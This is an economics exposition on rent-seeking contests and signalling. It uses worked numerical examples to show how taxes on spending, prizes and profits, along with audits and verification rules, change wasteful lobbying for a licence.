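Firms in the lottery stop sooner when additional effort is harder, because a fixed rule determines how much that effort raises their chances of winning. In the tournament, the ministry knows that long submissions are hard to write, so it infers more about quality from each extra page, which restores the firms' reason to write it.

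### A charge on the cost of signals

Suppose the government charges firms t for every 1 they spend on signals. A signal that used to cost a firm D(a)/qˢ now costs it (1 + t)D(a)/qˢ. For the firms this is the same as a more difficult task, so their outlay is still b/(b + s) of the reward. The following split, worked here from Frankel and Kartik's result, shows where the money goes:

resource cost = b/(b + s) · Vqᵇ / (1 + t)

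revenue = b/(b + s) · Vqᵇ · t/(1 + t)

Without the charge, the firm of quality 0.8 spends 40. With t = 0.25, it uses 32 in resources and pays 8 to the treasury. With t = 1, it uses 20 and pays 20. Either way it still has 40 left, and the ministry learns the firm's quality, provided the ministry knows about the charge and expects shorter submissions.

Truyts (2010), in *Signaling and Indirect Taxation*, proved a similar result for consumers who buy visible goods to show how rich they are. He starts from Richard Layard's remark that in a poor society a man proves his love with one rose, but in a rich society he must give a dozen. If the government taxes roses heavily enough, one rose will be enough again. People who want roses only as a signal spend the same amount as before, so the tax leaves them no worse off and the revenue is pure gain. In this extreme case the best tax is infinite, assuming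 observers can distinguish between tiny fractions of a rose.

Most signals have some use beyond signalling, and a tax can reduce that too. Someone who also enjoys roses for themselves has fewer to enjoy when a tax cuts a bouquet to a single rose, and a charge on submissions would discourage pages that the ministry needs as well as those written to impress it. Truyts also warns that a tax can make a signal less informative if observers can't tell taxed goods from untaxed ones, such as roses from a man's own garden. Similarly, a firm that hid some of its spending from the tax office could submit more pages for the same outlay and pass for a better firm.

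The charge must also be proportional to what each firm spends. A fee of 1 per page would be easier to collect, but it would shrink the good firms' cost advantage because all firms would pay the same amount per page. In the example with b = s = 1, the firm of quality 0.8 would write about 21 pages, spending 26.5 on writing and 21.2 on fees. Its total outlay would rise from 40 to about 48. A proportional charge with t = 1 would leave the outlay at 40, of which only 20 would be resources used in writing.

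### When the information is worth the cost

The waste ratio measures only what contestants lose, so a high ratio doesn't prove that signalling is harmful. Spence conceded that education could help put the right people in the right jobs, and said that its efficiency depends on the realistic alternatives. The simplest alternative is pooling, in which all contestants make the same effort (here none) and so look alike.

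Frankel and Kartik compare the two in a labour market where employers invest in the workers they hire, and an investment produces more with a better worker. Employers who know each worker's quality can invest more in the best, but employers who don't must treat everyone as average. Competition between employers passes the whole benefit on to workers. Writing E for the average over all workers, separation is better than pooling if

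s/(b + s) > (E(q))ᵇ / E(qᵇ)

The left side is the share of the benefit that remains after signalling. The right side is what employers achieve without information, as a share of what they could achieve with free information.

Suppose b is 2, V is 100, and quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Free information would yield an average of 33.3 per worker, and pooling yields 25. With s = 1, signalling uses up two thirds of the 33.3 and leaves 11.1. Signalling yields more than pooling only if s is above 6.

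Information is more valuable when workers differ more. If quality follows a log-normal distribution, which has a long upper tail, and b and s are still 2 and 1, separation is better once the top sixth of workers are at least about 2.9 times as good as the median. That seems demanding for most jobs, but perhaps not for research or entertainment, where a few people produce far more than the rest.

We can do a similar calculation for the licence. Suppose two firms compete in the signalling tournament with s = 1, and the public gains B times the quality of the winning firm. The better firm has an average quality of 2/3, and a firm chosen by coin toss has an average quality of 1/2, so the public gains B/6 from signalling. Signalling uses up resources worth 50, so it is worthwhile only if B is more than 300, three times the value of the licence to its holder. With a proportional charge of t = 1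 on signals, the firms use up 25, and the threshold for B falls to 150.

An awarder can sometimes learn what it needs without requiring effort from applicants. *No Screening is More Efficient with Multiple Objects* (2024) studies a planner who wants to give goods to the people who value them most but can't charge for them. When the goods differ, letting people choose their favourite from whatever is left partly matches goods to the people who value them, without requiring effort. The paper finds that this variety weakens the case for screening people by effort. This would apply to school places or public housing more than to a single licence.

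Organisations that certify quality may also have reasons to encourage too much signalling. In *Signaling Design*, Camboni, Niu and colleagues (2025) study schools that decide how closely to monitor students' effort. A single school would choose the best policy for society. Competing schools, however, try to attract the ablest students by offering more informative monitoring, which lets those students set themselves apart by working harder. Everyone ends up in the right job, but the extra effort leaves society worse off.

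## What taxes do to effort, waste and profit

A charge on signals can turn part of what firms spend into revenue and leave them no worse off. A tax can do something similar when effort wins the licence directly, as in Tullock's lottery, but the outcome depends on whether the government taxes the firms' spending, the prize, or the profit left after spending. Suppose again that two firms each value the licence at 100. Without a tax, each spends 25 and expects a profit of 25, so together they use up 50 and keep 50. Suppose too that the tax office sees all their spending, although in practice they would have a reason to hide it.

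### Taxes on spending, prizes and profits

Under an expenditure tax, a firm pays t to the treasury for every unit it spends on effort. Its expected gain is

V · p − (1 + t)x

where p is its chance of winning. A higher unit cost affects effort in the same way as a smaller prize, so the firm behaves as if there were no tax and the prize were only V/(1 + t). Each of the two firms therefore chooses

x = V / (4(1 + t))

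With a tax of 100 per cent, each firm spends 12.5 on effort and pays 12.5 in tax. Its outlay is still 25 and it still wins half the time, so it expects to gain 25, as before. The treasury collects 25 in total, which equals the value of the resources the firms have stopped using.

The tax leaves neither firm worse off because each benefits when its rival reduces its effort. If the government taxed only one of them, that firm would be in the same position as the earlier firm with a unit cost of 2. It would win one time in three, and its expected gain would fall from 25 to 11.1, while its rival's would rise to 44.4.

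A prize tax takes a share τ of the prize from the winner and allows no deduction for effort. A firm's expected gain is (1 − τ)V · p − x, so each firm spends (1 − τ)V/4. At a 50 per cent rate, each firm again spends 12.5, but the winner now pays 50 in tax and each firm expects to gain only 12.5. Half of the treasury's 50 comes from resources saved and half from the firms' profits.

A profit tax leaves effort unchanged if firms can deduct everything they spend and the treasury refunds the same share of a loser's loss as it takes of a winner's profit. A firm then expects to keep (1 − τ)(V · p − x). The tax cuts expected profit by the same proportion at every level of effort, so each firm still spends 25. At a tax rate of 50 per cent, the winner pays 37.5 on a profit of 75, and the loser gets back 12.5, half its loss. The treasury collects a net 25, all of it out of the firms' profits.

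Real tax systems are often less generous to losers, especially to a firm with no other income from which to deduct a loss. Suppose the government taxes the winner's profit and gives the loser nothing. A firm's expected gain is then

p(1 − τ)(V − x) − (1 − p)x

For two equal firms, p is one half and one more unit of effort raises it by 1/(4x). Setting the gain from that unit to zero gives

x = (1 − τ)V / (4 − 3τ)

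At a tax rate of 50 per cent, each firm spends 20. Effort falls because the tax halves the reward for winning but reduces the cost of effort only for the winner. Effort falls by less than under the prize tax, which allows no deduction.

| Tax | Total effort | Revenue | Left for the firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 100% of spending | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 50% of the prize | 25 | 50 | 25 |
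| 50% of profit, with losses refunded | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 50% of the winner's profit only | 40 | 40 | 20 |

A government that considers the firms' profit undeserved may prefer the prize tax, which saves as many resources as the expenditure tax and raises twice the revenue. Raising the expenditure tax would not reduce that profit. At 300 per cent, effort would fall to 12.5 and revenue would rise to 37.5, but the firms would still make a profit of 50.

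### When a tax has no burden

Glazer and Konrad showed in *Taxation of rent-seeking activities* (1999) that such taxes can raise revenue without a burden. They considered taxes on realised profits and on spending, both in a lottery and in an all-pay auction, and looked for the conditions under which a tax leaves effort unchanged or raises revenue without reducing profits. They cite Yew-Kwang Ng's 1987 paper on diamonds, which makes a similar argument about goods that people value for being expensive.

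The algebra above for an expenditure tax requires a fixed prize, the same tax rate for all contestants, and chances of winning that depend only on the ratio between efforts. The contestants don't have to be equal. If the firms value the licence at 100 and 50, a tax of 100 per cent halves their efforts to 11.1 and 5.6. The first firm still wins two times in three, and the two firms' expected gains are still 44.4 and 5.6.

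The condition about ratios is the most likely to fail. Under the difference rule with k at 0.05, the firm that values the licence at 100 spends 19, while its rival, which values it at 50, spends nothing. A 20 per cent tax cuts the first firm's effort to 8 and its chance of winning from 72 to 60 per cent. Its expected gain falls from 53 to 50, while the rival still spends nothing and its expected gain rises from 14 to 20.

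In an all-pay auction between two firms that each value the licence at 100, competition leaves no profit to tax. The averages, worked here from the equilibrium in random bids, are:

| Tax | Total effort | Revenue | Left for the firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 100% of spending | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 50% of the prize | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 50% of profit, with losses refunded | 100 | 0 | 0 |
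| 50% of the winner's profit only | 77 | 23 | 0 |

The prize tax now leaves the firms no worse off either, because they were already breaking even. A profit tax that refunds losses raises nothing on average, since the refunds offset the receipts. But if the firms value the licence at 100 and 50, the stronger one expects a profit of 50. An expenditure tax leaves that profit unchanged, while a 50 per cent prize tax halves it.

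The main result still holds when contestants have private information, each knowing only their own valuation. Sela and Minchuk (2021), in *Subsidy and Taxation in All-Pay Auctions under Incomplete Information*, find that changing everyone's cost of effort in the same proportion leaves each contestant's expected gain unchanged. If each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, a 100 per cent tax still halves the resources used but reduces effort by less than half. For example, effort falls by 29 per cent if cost rises with the square of effort. Someone who wants the effort, such as the organiser of a research competition, might therefore gain from taxing it.

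Minchuk and Sela (2024) show in *Carrots and sticks* that, in this setting, a tax on the winner's profit discourages all contestants except those with the highest possible valuation. Suppose two firms compete for a licence in an all-pay auction, and each firm's valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. By their formula, a 50 per cent tax cuts the spending of a firm that values the licence at 50 from 12.5 to 8.3. A firm that values it at 100 spends 50 with or without the tax. That firm is almost certain to win, so it can count on deducting its spending, as it could under a profit tax that refunds losses. The weaker firm is more likely to lose, in which case it bears the full cost of its spending.

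### Taxes and the number of contestants

So far the number of firms has been fixed. Suppose instead that any firm can compete after paying for a feasibility study that costs F. With an expenditure tax on effort, each of n firms pays the same total outlay on effort as before, so it still expects to gain V/n² − F. The number that enter is still √(V/F). Under a prize tax, the expected gain is (1 − τ)V/n² − F, and fewer firms enter. For a licence worth 100 and a study that costs 1, the results are:

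| Tax | Firms that enter | Effort | Studies | Revenue | Left for the firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 100% of effort | 10 | 45 | 10 | 45 | 0 |
| 100% of effort and studies | 7 | 42.9 | 7 | 49.9 | 0.3 |
| 50% of the prize | 7 | 42.9 | 7 | 50 | 0.1 |

Free entry removes the main objection to the prize tax, which was that half of its revenue came out of profits when there were two firms and no entry. Here entry had already used up the profits, so the whole 50 comes from money that firms would otherwise have spent on lobbying and studies. The prize tax also saves more resources than a tax on effort alone, because it keeps three firms from commissioning studies. An expenditure tax can match this only if it covers the cost of entering the contest as well as competing in it. That would be hard because a feasibility study looks like an ordinary business expense.

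### Taxing one contestant to subsidise another

A government could also tax contestants at different rates. *Equity and Effectiveness of Optimal Taxation in Contests under an All-Pay Auction* (Mealem and Nitzan, 2012) studies an organiser who knows how much each firm values the licence and wants as much effort as possible, perhaps because the effort consists of bribes. The organiser can tax one firm's prize and subsidise the other's, as long as taxes and subsidies balance on average.

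If the firms value the licence at 100 and 50, they spend 33.3 in total under Tullock's lottery. Suppose the organiser charges the first firm 25 if it wins and pays the second firm 25 if it wins. Winning is now worth 75 to each firm. They win equally often, so the payments balance on average, and total effort rises to 37.5.

In a lottery, total effort is highest when the strong firm keeps some of its advantage. It then wins more often, so a smaller tax on it can pay for a relatively large subsidy to the weak firm. By the formulas in the paper, the best scheme here takes about 17 from the strong firm and gives about 20 to the weak one. Their stakes become 83 and 70, for a total of 153 instead of 150, and total effort is 38.0. In an all-pay auction, where a gap between the firms discourages effort more, Mealem and Nitzan prove that equal stakes produce the most effort. Equalizing the stakes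 in this example would double effort from 37.5 to 75.

A government that wanted less lobbying would instead widen the gap between the firms' prizes. If it took 25 from only the weak firm's prize, total effort in the lottery would fall from 33.3 to 20. The strong firm, which values the licence more, would also win it 80 per cent of the time instead of 67. This would be hard to defend in public because it penalises a firm for being smaller.

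If the government may keep the money, the logical end point is to tax away the weak firm's whole prize and nearly all of the strong firm's. The weak firm then stays out, the strong one wins with almost no effort, and the government collects nearly 100, in effect selling the strong firm the licence for just under its value to that firm. All of these schemes require the government to know each firm's valuation. Minchuk and Sela point out that if it doesn't, it has to set the same rates for everyone before the contest.

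### When the tax office cannot tell rent-seeking from work

The tax office can apply an expenditure tax only to spending it can identify, but a lawyer who does both productive work and rent-seeking reports the income from both as one figure. Rothschild and Scheuer (2014), in *Optimal Taxation with Rent-Seeking*, ask how a government should set income tax when it can see how much people earn but not how they earn it.

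Rothschild and Scheuer show that a Pigouvian tax, which equals the harm an activity does to others, is usually the wrong amount for rent-seeking, because a tax that reduces some people's rent-seeking changes how well it pays for everyone else. Suppose half of the income at some level comes from rent-seeking, and each dollar earned that way costs other people 60 cents. The average harm is 30 cents per dollar of income, so a Pigouvian tax would add 30 percentage points to the tax rate at that level.

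In their simplest example, people divide a fixed rent in proportion to their effort. Suppose, using numbers chosen for this report, that the rent is 100. Specialists who can't do anything else spend 60 hours seeking rent. Other people have 200 hours between them and can produce 1 an hour in ordinary work. They switch to rent-seeking until it also pays 1 an hour, which happens when total rent-seeking reaches 100 hours. They therefore spend 40 hours seeking rent and 160 producing, and total income is 260.

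Suppose a tax on the specialists makes them cut back to 50 hours. Rent-seeking would then pay 1.11 an hour, so other people would move 10 hours out of production to take the specialists' place. Total rent-seeking would return to 100 hours, and output would fall by 10, which is what the specialists used to earn in the hours they gave up. The specialists produce nothing, but their rent-seeking keeps others in productive work. Rothschild and Scheuer prove that in such a case the best marginal tax rate on the specialists can be zero, whereas the best tax on rent-seeking alone would be 100 per cent.

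The best correction can also be larger than the harm. Suppose rent-seeking consists of claiming credit for colleagues' work, so that it mainly lowers the reward for real work. A tax that discourages credit-claiming then draws more people into real work by making it relatively more attractive, which adds to the tax's benefit. The best correction is above the Pigouvian one, which equals the harm, if an extra hour of rent-seeking lowers the return to ordinary work by more than it lowers the return to rent-seeking, and below it if the reverse is true.

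Thomas Piketty and colleagues, and Benjamin Lockwood and colleagues, assumed that rent-seeking takes a fixed sum from everyone, whatever they do. In that case rent-seeking doesn't change the relative returns, and the simple Pigouvian correction is right. Rothschild and Scheuer's baseline calculation with American data from 2013 puts the best correction at only 53 per cent of the Pigouvian one, which would turn the 30 points above into about 16. This figure depends on assumptions about whom rent-seeking hurts, which nobody has measured well. In the version published in 2016, Rothschild and Scheuer therefore warn of the "hefty informational requirement" of correcting rent-seeking through income tax.

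Taxing rent-seeking is easier if rents show up as a separate kind of income. In *Efficiency and Equity*, Heijdra and Heijnen (2021) model an economy in which people either work for a wage or compete for shares of a monopoly's profit. People differ in their aptitude for rent-seeking, and the monopoly earns more when more people work. The government taxes non-wage income and divides the revenue equally among everyone.

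One of their examples spreads aptitude evenly between zero and a maximum and sets the tax at 20 per cent. Solving it with a wage of 100 gives the following:

| | No tax | 20% tax on income other than wages |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who seek rents | 35.6% | 31.5% |
| Income of a worker | 100 | 109.7 |
| Income of the most able rent-seeker | 155.4 | 155.7 |

Even the most able rent-seeker gains slightly. That person pays more in tax than they get back from the equal payment, but shares a larger profit with fewer rivals. A higher rate would do even better in this example. As it approached 100 per cent, everyone would work and receive about 171. The result depends on an upper limit to aptitude. Without one, a few people with extraordinary talent for rent-seeking would lose more in tax than they gained from having fewer rivals. The result also depends on the tax falling only on rents,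 but income other than wages includes the return on savings and investment, and a rate near 100 per cent would take almost all of that return.

### Taxes on wages

An ordinary tax on wages could either increase or reduce rent-seeking. *Can taxes raise output and reduce inequality?* (Prettner and Rostam-Afschar, 2020) argues that it reduces lobbying. In the paper's model, some people spend a fixed share of their after-tax income on lobbyists, who transfer money to them from everyone else. If half the population spends a sixth of its after-tax income this way, lobbyists make up 6.7 per cent of the workforce at a 20 per cent tax rate and 5 per cent at a 40 per cent rate. Those who leave lobbying move to work that the model counts as productive, so measured output rises.

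That conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that people buy lobbying like a consumer good, regardless of what they gain from it. The model also holds working hours fixed, so it leaves out the usual harm from income tax. Prettner and Rostam-Afschar say they isolate one effect and do not claim that higher taxes are beneficial overall.

When people compete with their own time, a tax can have the opposite effect. In *Rent Seeking and the Excess Burden of Taxation*, Kahana and Klunover (2014) consider people who divide their time between taxed work, leisure and a contest for an untaxed prize. A wage tax reduces their take-home pay, so they give up less in earnings for each hour they spend on the contest.

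For example, suppose two people compete for a prize of 100 under Tullock's lottery, and each unit of effort takes 1 in materials and an hour that could earn 1 in wages. A unit costs 2, so each person makes 12.5 units of effort, at a total cost of 50. A 40 per cent tax on wages lowers the private cost of a unit to 1.6, and each now makes 15.6 units. Society still loses 2 per unit, because an hour of work still produces 1, so the resource cost rises to 62.5. The wage tax subsidizes effort, which is the opposite of what an expenditure tax does.

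The excess burden of a tax is the amount by which the harm to taxpayers exceeds the revenue. Kahana and Klunover prove that the chance to compete for a rent increases this burden if people are indifferent to risk and don't choose less leisure as they get richer. They find the same for a particular form of risk aversion. The burden grows because wages are taxed more heavily than rents. If the 40 per cent tax also applied to the prize, and contestants could deduct their materials, each would go back to 12.5 units.

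### Lobbying and the American tax code

Since 1994, American businesses have been unable to deduct most of the cost of lobbying Congress, state legislatures and senior federal officials from their taxable profits. A 2017 law extended the rule to lobbying of local councils. A trade association must either tell its members what share of their dues goes to lobbying, so that they don't deduct it, or pay a tax on that spending itself.

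In the model, a profit tax with no deduction for effort has the same effect as a tax on the prize. If the licence yields taxable profit and lobbying is not deductible, the two firms would spend 32.5 in total at the 35 per cent corporate rate that applied until 2017, and 39.5 at the 21 per cent rate that replaced it. They would spend 50 at either rate if lobbying were deductible and the loser could use the deduction.

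Often, however, the prize is itself a tax break, and a firm pays no tax on a tax credit. If lobbying were deductible, the tax system would then subsidise competition for an untaxed prize. At a rate of 35 per cent, a unit of effort would cost a firm 0.65 after tax, and total effort would be 77. Denying the deduction brings total effort back to 50, its level without taxes. The same rule can therefore discourage lobbying for a licence but only remove a subsidy to lobbying for a tax credit.

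There is little evidence of the rule's effect. The modern system of federal lobbying reports began only in 1996, two years after businesses lost the deduction, so there is no good record of what they spent before. The cut in the corporate rate offers a rough check. The model predicts that the cut would raise lobbying for taxable prizes by about a fifth. Reported spending on federal lobbying rose only slightly, from about $3.4 billion in 2017 to about $3.5 billion in 2019. But many of those who lobby don't pay corporate tax, and the debate over the tax law had attracted a lot of lobbying in 2017.

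Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed a true expenditure tax on lobbying in 2019, while running for president, but Congress did not adopt it. An organisation would have paid nothing on its first $500,000 of lobbying in a year, 35 per cent on spending between $500,000 and $1 million, 60 per cent between $1 million and $5 million, and 75 per cent above that.

In Tullock's lottery, such a tax could leave large lobbyists better off. Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 20 million dollars. Without the tax, each spends 5 million and expects to gain 5 million. With the tax, an extra dollar of effort costs 1.60 dollars, so each spends only 3.125 million on effort, plus 1.45 million in tax. Each company's total outlay falls to 4.575 million and its expected gain rises to 5.425 million. The companies gain because they cut back as much as if the 60 per cent rate applied to all their spending,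 but they pay it on only part. Forecasts based on past spending can also overstate revenue. Applying the rates to the original 5 million would predict 2.575 million from each company, nearly twice what it would pay.

### Information and the right to petition

Critics of such taxes object that lobbying gives officials information they need. For example, a ministry drafting a safety rule may learn from manufacturers that one of its requirements is impossible to meet. If every unit of lobbying gave the public information worth more than its cost, a tax would do harm. More plausibly, the first submissions are informative and later ones mostly repeat them.

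Suppose a total effort of E gives the public information worth 10√E. The two firms' 50 units produce information worth 70.7, or 20.7 more than they cost, but the last unit adds only 0.7. Extra units are worth their cost only until the total reaches 25, the level a 100 per cent expenditure tax would produce. The information would then be worth 50, for a net benefit of 25. A 300 per cent tax would cut effort to 12.5 and the net benefit to 22.9. The objection is therefore a good reason to limit the tax, but it is a reason to have no tax only if officials get too little lobbying even without one. This may be true of obscure technical rules that few people follow, and a uniform rate would make no allowance for them.

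The other objection is legal and moral. The US First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, and a tax on petitioning looks like a penalty for using that right. In *Cammarano v. United States* (1959), the Supreme Court upheld the denial of tax deductions for lobbying, on the grounds that the government need not subsidise it. A special tax on lobbying is more vulnerable to legal challenge. In *Minneapolis Star* (1983), the court struck down a Minnesota tax on newspapers' paper and ink. The tax exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so it fell on only a few large papers. A lobbying tax with a high threshold would similarly single out large lobbyists.

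Supporters could reply that a uniform tax without a threshold need not change anyone's relative influence. Suppose a citizens' group has only 10 to spend against a company that values winning at 100. The company's best response is to spend 21.6, which gives the group a 32 per cent chance of winning. With a 100 per cent tax, the group can afford only 5 units of effort, but the company cuts back to 10.8 and the group's chance stays the same. A group that relied on unpaid volunteers would gain, because the tax would not apply to their time. This reply answers the complaint about fairness better than the complaint about rights, since both sides would still have to pay to be heard.

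A prize tax avoids much of this difficulty because the government charges for the licence rather than for applying for it. It works best when the prize has a market value, as a broadcasting or mining licence does. If the prize is a favourable clause in a regulation, the tax office would have to estimate its value to each company that benefited, and those companies would have a strong incentive to lobby over the estimate.

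## What verification changes, and why it matters what is verified

A tax on lobbying works only if the tax office can observe the lobbying, and the results so far assume that it observes all of it at no cost. In practice, the government has to check, and it can do so in three ways: find out how well each firm would run the service (the firm's merit), measure more accurately which firm has made the greater effort, or audit what the firms have spent. Checking merit reduces lobbying, while measuring effort more accurately usually increases it. Auditing spending helps only if the tax is low enough, or hiding is expensive enough, that firms prefer to pay the tax.

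### Checking merit

Suppose two firms again compete for a licence worth 100 under Tullock's lottery, but the ministry also investigates them. With probability q, it finds out which firm is better and gives that firm the licence, whatever the two have spent. Otherwise it decides by the lottery. A firm that thinks it has a chance m of being the better one expects to gain

q · m · V + (1 − q) · V · p − x

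Effort does not affect the first term, so each firm acts as if the prize were only (1 − q)V and spends (1 − q)V/4. When q is 0.6, each firm spends 10, and the total falls from 50 to 20. The better firm wins 80 per cent of the time, because it gets all the awards that a check settles and half of the rest. A firm's opinion of itself affects how much it expects to gain but not how much it spends.

Checking also has a cost, which rises steeply if the easy cases are settled first and the very hard ones last. If settling a share q of awards this way costs 50q², lobbying and checking together cost 50(1 − q) + 50q², which is lowest when q is 0.5, at 37.5. If the better firm is also worth 40 more to the public than its rival, each check brings an additional average benefit of 20, because the lottery would have chosen the wrong firm half the time. The best q is then 0.7.

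The ministry may not want to keep to this plan, because by the time it investigates, the firms have already spent their money and the only benefit left from checking is the 20 gained from a better choice. It would then settle only 20 per cent of awards by checking, and firms that expected this would spend 40 in total instead of 15. A law that requires the investigation, or an independent examiner with a fixed budget, would therefore save resources even if some checks no longer seemed worthwhile by the time they were made.

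### Checks and free entry

These savings depend on a fixed number of firms. Suppose instead that any firm can apply after paying 1 for a feasibility study. If firms have no idea how they compare with each other, each of n applicants has a 1/n chance of being the best, and expects to gain

V/n − (1 − q)(n − 1)V/n² − 1

Without checks, ten firms enter and break even. If q rose to 0.6, those ten would each expect a profit of 5.4, so more firms would apply until there were 60 and the profit was gone. The 60 firms would spend 39 on lobbying and 60 on studies.

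The result is very different if one firm knows that it is the best and the others know that they are not. The others can win only when no check takes place, so each expects to gain just (1 − q)V/n² − 1, and most of them stay out. The table gives the combined cost of lobbying and studies, leaving out the cost of the checks:

| Chance that a check settles the award | Firms that enter if none knows its merit | Their total cost | Firms that enter if all know which is best | Their total cost |
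|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 60% | 60 | 99.3 | 6 | 39.3 |
| 90% | 90 | 99.9 | 3 | 9.7 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |

When firms don't know their own merit, a perfect check makes the contest a lottery from their point of view. Lobbying can't help them, so more firms enter, until their combined entry fees use up the value of the prize. The larger field may give the public a better firm, but the firms spend just as much in total. Real applicants probably know something about their own merit but not everything, so a ministry that publishes precise criteria in advance may reduce waste more than one that investigates thoroughly using criteria nobody can predict.

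An application fee would also help. If the ministry always checked and charged 49 to apply, only two ignorant firms would enter. They would spend a total of 2 on studies and pay 98 in fees to the treasury. But the ministry would then be choosing the better of two firms instead of the best of a hundred.

### Measuring effort more precisely

A ministry might put the same energy into examining the submissions, scoring every argument and counting every letter of support to judge more reliably which firm had done more. This raises r in Tullock's rule. Two equal firms make a total effort of 50r, so the total rises from 25 to 50 to 100 as r rises from 0.5 to 1 to 2. Both firms respond to the better measurement by doing more, but their efforts remain equal, so neither gains an advantage.

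Worse measurement has the opposite effect. The contest rule that Wasser studies adds a constant σ to everyone's effort:

pᵢ = (xᵢ + σ) / (x₁ + … + xₙ + nσ)

Amegashie proposed the rule in 2006 and meant the constant σ as a simple way to add noise, though it can also represent a free credit, as in the earlier example. When σ is 10, a firm that spends 30 against a rival's 20 wins 57 per cent of the time instead of 60. Two equal firms then each spend V/4 − σ, which is 15, and they stop lobbying once σ reaches 25.

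Noise reduces total spending more when there are more firms. With n equal firms, each spends σ less than it would without noise, so the total falls by nσ. When σ is 5, two firms spend a total of 40 instead of 50, and ten firms also spend a total of 40, instead of 90.

Making the comparison less precise is an improvement only if effort is useless. If the submissions inform the ministry, or if good firms find them easier to write, a less precise comparison loses information. But officials can easily confuse a check on effort with a check on merit, since a long and polished submission looks like evidence of a good firm. Suppose a new scoring system settles half of all awards on merit, but doubles r from 1 to 2 in the other half. Total effort is then 50 × 2 × 0.5 = 50, the same as before.

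### Checking spending

A tax on lobbying gives firms a reason to disguise it. American law, for example, counts people as lobbyists only if lobbying takes up at least 20 per cent of the time they spend working for a client over three months. A company can therefore avoid registering anyone by spreading its meetings among many people who each lobby only part of the time, and who will probably do it less efficiently.

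Let a hidden unit of effort take 1 + h in resources, where h is the concealment premium. An open unit takes 1 in resources and costs the firm another t in tax. The firm chooses whichever is cheaper, so it declares everything when t is below h and hides everything when t is above h. Suppose h is 0.5 and a firm that is indifferent declares its spending. Two firms competing for a prize of 100 then produce these totals, worked here from Tullock's lottery:

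| Tax on declared spending | Effort | Resources used | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 25% | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| 50% | 33.3 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| 60% | 33.3 | 50 | 0 |
| 100% | 33.3 | 50 | 0 |

Raising the tax from 50 to 60 per cent eliminates all the revenue and returns the waste to its level without a tax. The firms still make only 33.3 units of effort, but each unit of effort now uses 1.5 units of resources. An official who looked only at the register would see no lobbying and might conclude that the tax had worked.

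Audits are useful here because they make hiding more expensive. If an audit programme raised h to 1, the government could set the tax at 100 per cent, which would cut resource use to 25 and raise revenue to 25. Compared with the best tax when h is 0.5, this saves 8.3 in resources, so the programme is worthwhile if it costs less than that. It would be worth more if the extra revenue replaced a harmful tax.

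Firms may differ in how well they can hide. Suppose one firm has a premium of 0.5 and its rival cannot hide anything. With a 100 per cent tax, a unit of effort costs the first firm 1.5 and its rival 2, so the first firm wins 57 per cent of the time. Resource use is 36.7 and revenue is 12.2. Less is wasted than when both firms can hide, but the tax favours the firm that is better at hiding.

The resources wasted also depend on what the premium consists of. Suppose hiding takes no extra resources, but the tax office discovers each hidden unit with a probability of one in five and charges a fine of 2.5 for it. The expected cost of a hidden unit is again 1.5, so firms behave exactly as before. With a 60 per cent tax they hide everything and make 33.3 units of effort. But they now use only 33.3 in resources, and the other 16.7 goes to the government in fines. A fine is a transfer, whereas the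 time of a dozen inefficient part-timers is lost. A government would therefore prefer to deter hiding with fines, at least as long as firms do not spend resources on escaping them.

### Deciding which claims to check

Checking everyone is expensive, so economists have asked when a check is worth its cost. Robert Townsend's 1979 work on costly state verification began this literature. In that work, one person knows something, such as how a business has done, and an outsider can find it out only by paying for an inspection.

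Verification is best aimed at claims that would benefit the person making them. Suppose a borrower's project earns anything from 0 to 100 with equal likelihood, and only the borrower sees the result. The lender can inspect the accounts at a cost of 10. It does better to demand a fixed repayment, say 40, than to inspect every time and take a share. The lender then inspects only when the borrower claims to be unable to pay the full 40, and takes whatever the project earned. The borrower gains nothing by lying, because any payment below 40 brings an inspection. Inspections happen only 40 per cent of the time, at an average cost of 4.

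A ministry that awards a licence usually faces several applicants and may not be able to charge them. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) solve this problem in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*. Every firm wants the licence and knows how much the public would gain if it won. The ministry can pay for a check that reveals the truth about any firm. It wants to choose the best firm while limiting its spending on checks.

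Suppose there are two firms, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to the public, and a check costs 8. The ministry could simply ask both firms for their values, check whichever reports more, and give it the licence if the report is true. Nobody would lie, because a liar who claimed the higher value would be caught. The ministry can then improve on this rule in steps:

1. If both firms report less than 8, a check would cost more than either is worth. The ministry can skip it and give the licence to firm 1.
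2. Firm 1 now gets the licence whenever both reports are below 8. So if firm 2 reports less than 8, the ministry can give it to firm 1 without a check, whatever firm 1 reports. Firm 1 has no reason to lie, since it wins anyway.
3. The ministry can raise the threshold for firm 2. If firm 2 reports 20, say, a check is unlikely to reveal that it is much better than firm 1, which is worth 50 on average.

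Firm 1 is now the "favoured agent". The best threshold is the report from firm 2 at which the ministry is indifferent between giving firm 1 the licence without a check and checking the higher report. If firm 2 reports 40, the higher of the two firms' values averages 58, or 50 after subtracting the cost of the check. Firm 1's average value is also 50, so the threshold is 40.

| Rule | Average value to the public, less the cost of checks |
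|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 50.0 |
| Always check the higher report | 58.7 |
| Favour firm 1 unless firm 2 reports at least 8 | 59.3 |
| Favour firm 1 unless firm 2 reports at least 40 | 60.8 |
| Know both values for free | 66.7 |

Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that no other rule does better, however many rounds of questions and checks it uses. Any equally good rule amounts to choosing at random between rules of this kind.

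The ministry should favour a firm that is good on average, whose value is fairly certain, or that is expensive to check, but the favoured firm does not always get the licence. In one example, with the numbers multiplied by 100, firm 1 is worth 100 on average and is very expensive to check. Firm 2 is worth between 99 and 199 and costs almost nothing to check. The ministry favours firm 1, but firm 2 nearly always passes the threshold, so firm 1 gets the licence only slightly more than 1 per cent of the time.

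Firms have no reason to lobby under this rule, because a report costs nothing and lobbying does not affect the decision. In the two-firm example, the ministry checks 60 per cent of the time, at an average cost of 4.8, compared with the 50 that firms would spend on lobbying in the lottery.

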